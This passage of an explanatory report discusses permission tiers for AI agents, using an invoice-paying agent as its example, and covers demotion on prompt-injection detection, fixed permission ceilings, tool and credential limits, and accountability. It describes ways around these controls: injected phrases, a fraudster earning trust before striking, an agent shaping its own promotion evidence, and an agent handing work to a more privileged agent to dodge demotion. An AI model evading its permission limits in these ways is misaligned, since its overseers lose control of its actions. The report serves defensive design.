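Outsiders could exploit automatic demotion. AWS demotes an agent when it detects an attempted prompt injection, so someone could send the payments agent invoices containing suspicious phrases to delay its work. A delay is much better than a fraudulent payment, but the firm would need enough staff to handle the delays.

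AWS offers its weights and tiers as a starting template and reports no results from using them. It also sells the services the design runs on.

Other proposals base permissions less on a single score. For coding agents, *Soei* (2026) requires different evidence at each level and demotes an agent when replayed tests or live results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but permissions in critical infrastructure would change with the current risk.

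### What a good record can miss

A record of ordinary work may provide very little evidence of how an agent handles rare or hostile cases. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, and the agent would pay every fraudulent invoice it received. It would still have a 22 per cent chance of receiving none among its first 3,000 invoices, and so of being promoted with a perfect record.

A fraudster can also adapt to the promotion process. A supplier could send honest invoices for three months so that the agent earns a higher limit, and then send a false one. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that competence at a task does not show that an agent can resist manipulation. It adds that an agent often produces the test results and task histories that people use to judge it, which gives it some control over its own promotion.

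*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that an agent's record describes only the model version, instructions and surrounding software that produced it. If the developer replaces the model every two months, the agent will never complete a trial that takes 60 working days.

One reply from defenders of earned autonomy is that firms can test for rare and hostile cases instead of waiting for them. The firm could run a new model overnight on 3,000 old invoices with several hundred frauds mixed in. AWS blocks the release of any version that makes even one unauthorised tool call in its adversarial tests. Such testing largely answers the objection about changing models, since retesting takes hours instead of months. It answers the objection about fraud less well, because the tests can include only tricks that somebody has thought of.

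Another reply is that people also earn promotion through mostly routine work. A new clerk who handles ordinary invoices well may get a higher spending limit without ever facing a clever fraud. The comparison is fair, but employers, as Shajari notes, also rely on employees' professional duties and their fear of losing their jobs or reputations; an agent has no comparable reason to be careful.

The best reply is to limit what any record can earn. Zhang and Zhang propose a fixed ceiling, which only a new human authorisation can raise:

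**active permissions = earned permissions ∩ ceiling**

The symbol ∩ means the agent gets only the permissions in both sets. If the payments agent's record would justify payments of up to £2,000 but the ceiling is £500, the agent can pay up to £500. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed its ceiling as long as every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot alter, the monitor never underestimates what an action will do, and any agents it delegates to stay under the same ceiling. The proof does not show how to choose a good ceiling. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often permissions become outdated in practice or how much work renewing them would take.

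A ceiling limits the harm a misleading record can do, so earned autonomy is reasonable for small payments to known suppliers. It is much harder to justify for adding payees or changing a reactor's shutdown limit, because one mistake could do too much harm and a firm could never collect enough evidence. Those actions should always require a person, however well the agent performs elsewhere.

### Enforcing the level

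Demoting an agent works only if its permissions change, because an instruction in the prompt does not block any action. IMDA adds that different users may word the same instruction differently, whereas a rule in the software applies to all of them. Instructions are still useful for things that are hard to define exactly, such as the tone of an email to a supplier.

Safin and Balta describe three ways to build limits into an agent's tools. Designers can leave a tool out, restrict the values a tool accepts, or have a tool create a draft that takes effect only after a separate step. The payments agent could have no tool for adding payees, a payment tool that rejects anything above £500, and another that only drafts larger payments. AWS enforces its tiers at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Demoting an agent restores a rule that blocks certain actions and removes the blocked tools from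 the list the agent sees.

Separate credentials make these limits easier to manage. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and never giving it more access than the person who authorised it has. The payments agent could have one key for reading invoices, another for drafting payments and a third for making small payments. The firm could then demote the agent by cancelling the third key. If the agent used the finance officer's login instead, the firm could not lower the agent's limit without lowering the officer's, and could not tell from the bank's records which of them had made a payment.

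Lowering a level also needs to account for actions already in progress. If the firm demotes the agent at noon, 30 payments the agent submitted that morning may still be waiting at the bank. Shajari's design gives each set of permissions a version number and checks that number again just before an action takes effect. A payment authorised under version 41 would fail once version 42 was in force, unless it received fresh approval.

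An agent could also get around a demotion by passing work to another agent with more access. AWS prevents this by applying the lowest tier of any agent in the chain.

### Who is accountable

IMDA says the organisation remains accountable for its agents at every level. As autonomy increases, more of the responsibility within the organisation moves to the people who set the rules. If a clerk asks the agent to read one invoice and it gets the total wrong, the clerk can correct it. If the agent recommends a payment, whoever accepts the recommendation is responsible for the decision. If it pays small invoices on its own, mistakes are more likely to reflect the limits the finance director approved.

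Each of these duties needs a named holder. *Trust Is Not a Score* proposes recording who is accountable, who handles the fallback and who can veto an action. At PwC Singapore, where agents draft sections of internal reports, the owner of each use is responsible for ensuring proper oversight. A central team builds the system and watches for model changes, a risk team advises on controls, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

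IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers cover security, performance and data protection. A firm should also ask for notice before a supplier changes the model, since it may otherwise rely on a record that no longer applies.

Naming a supervisor does not make that person responsible for everything the agent does. If a clerk has 72 seconds to check each invoice and misses a fraud that takes three minutes to find, the manager who approved that workload should be held responsible, not the clerk.
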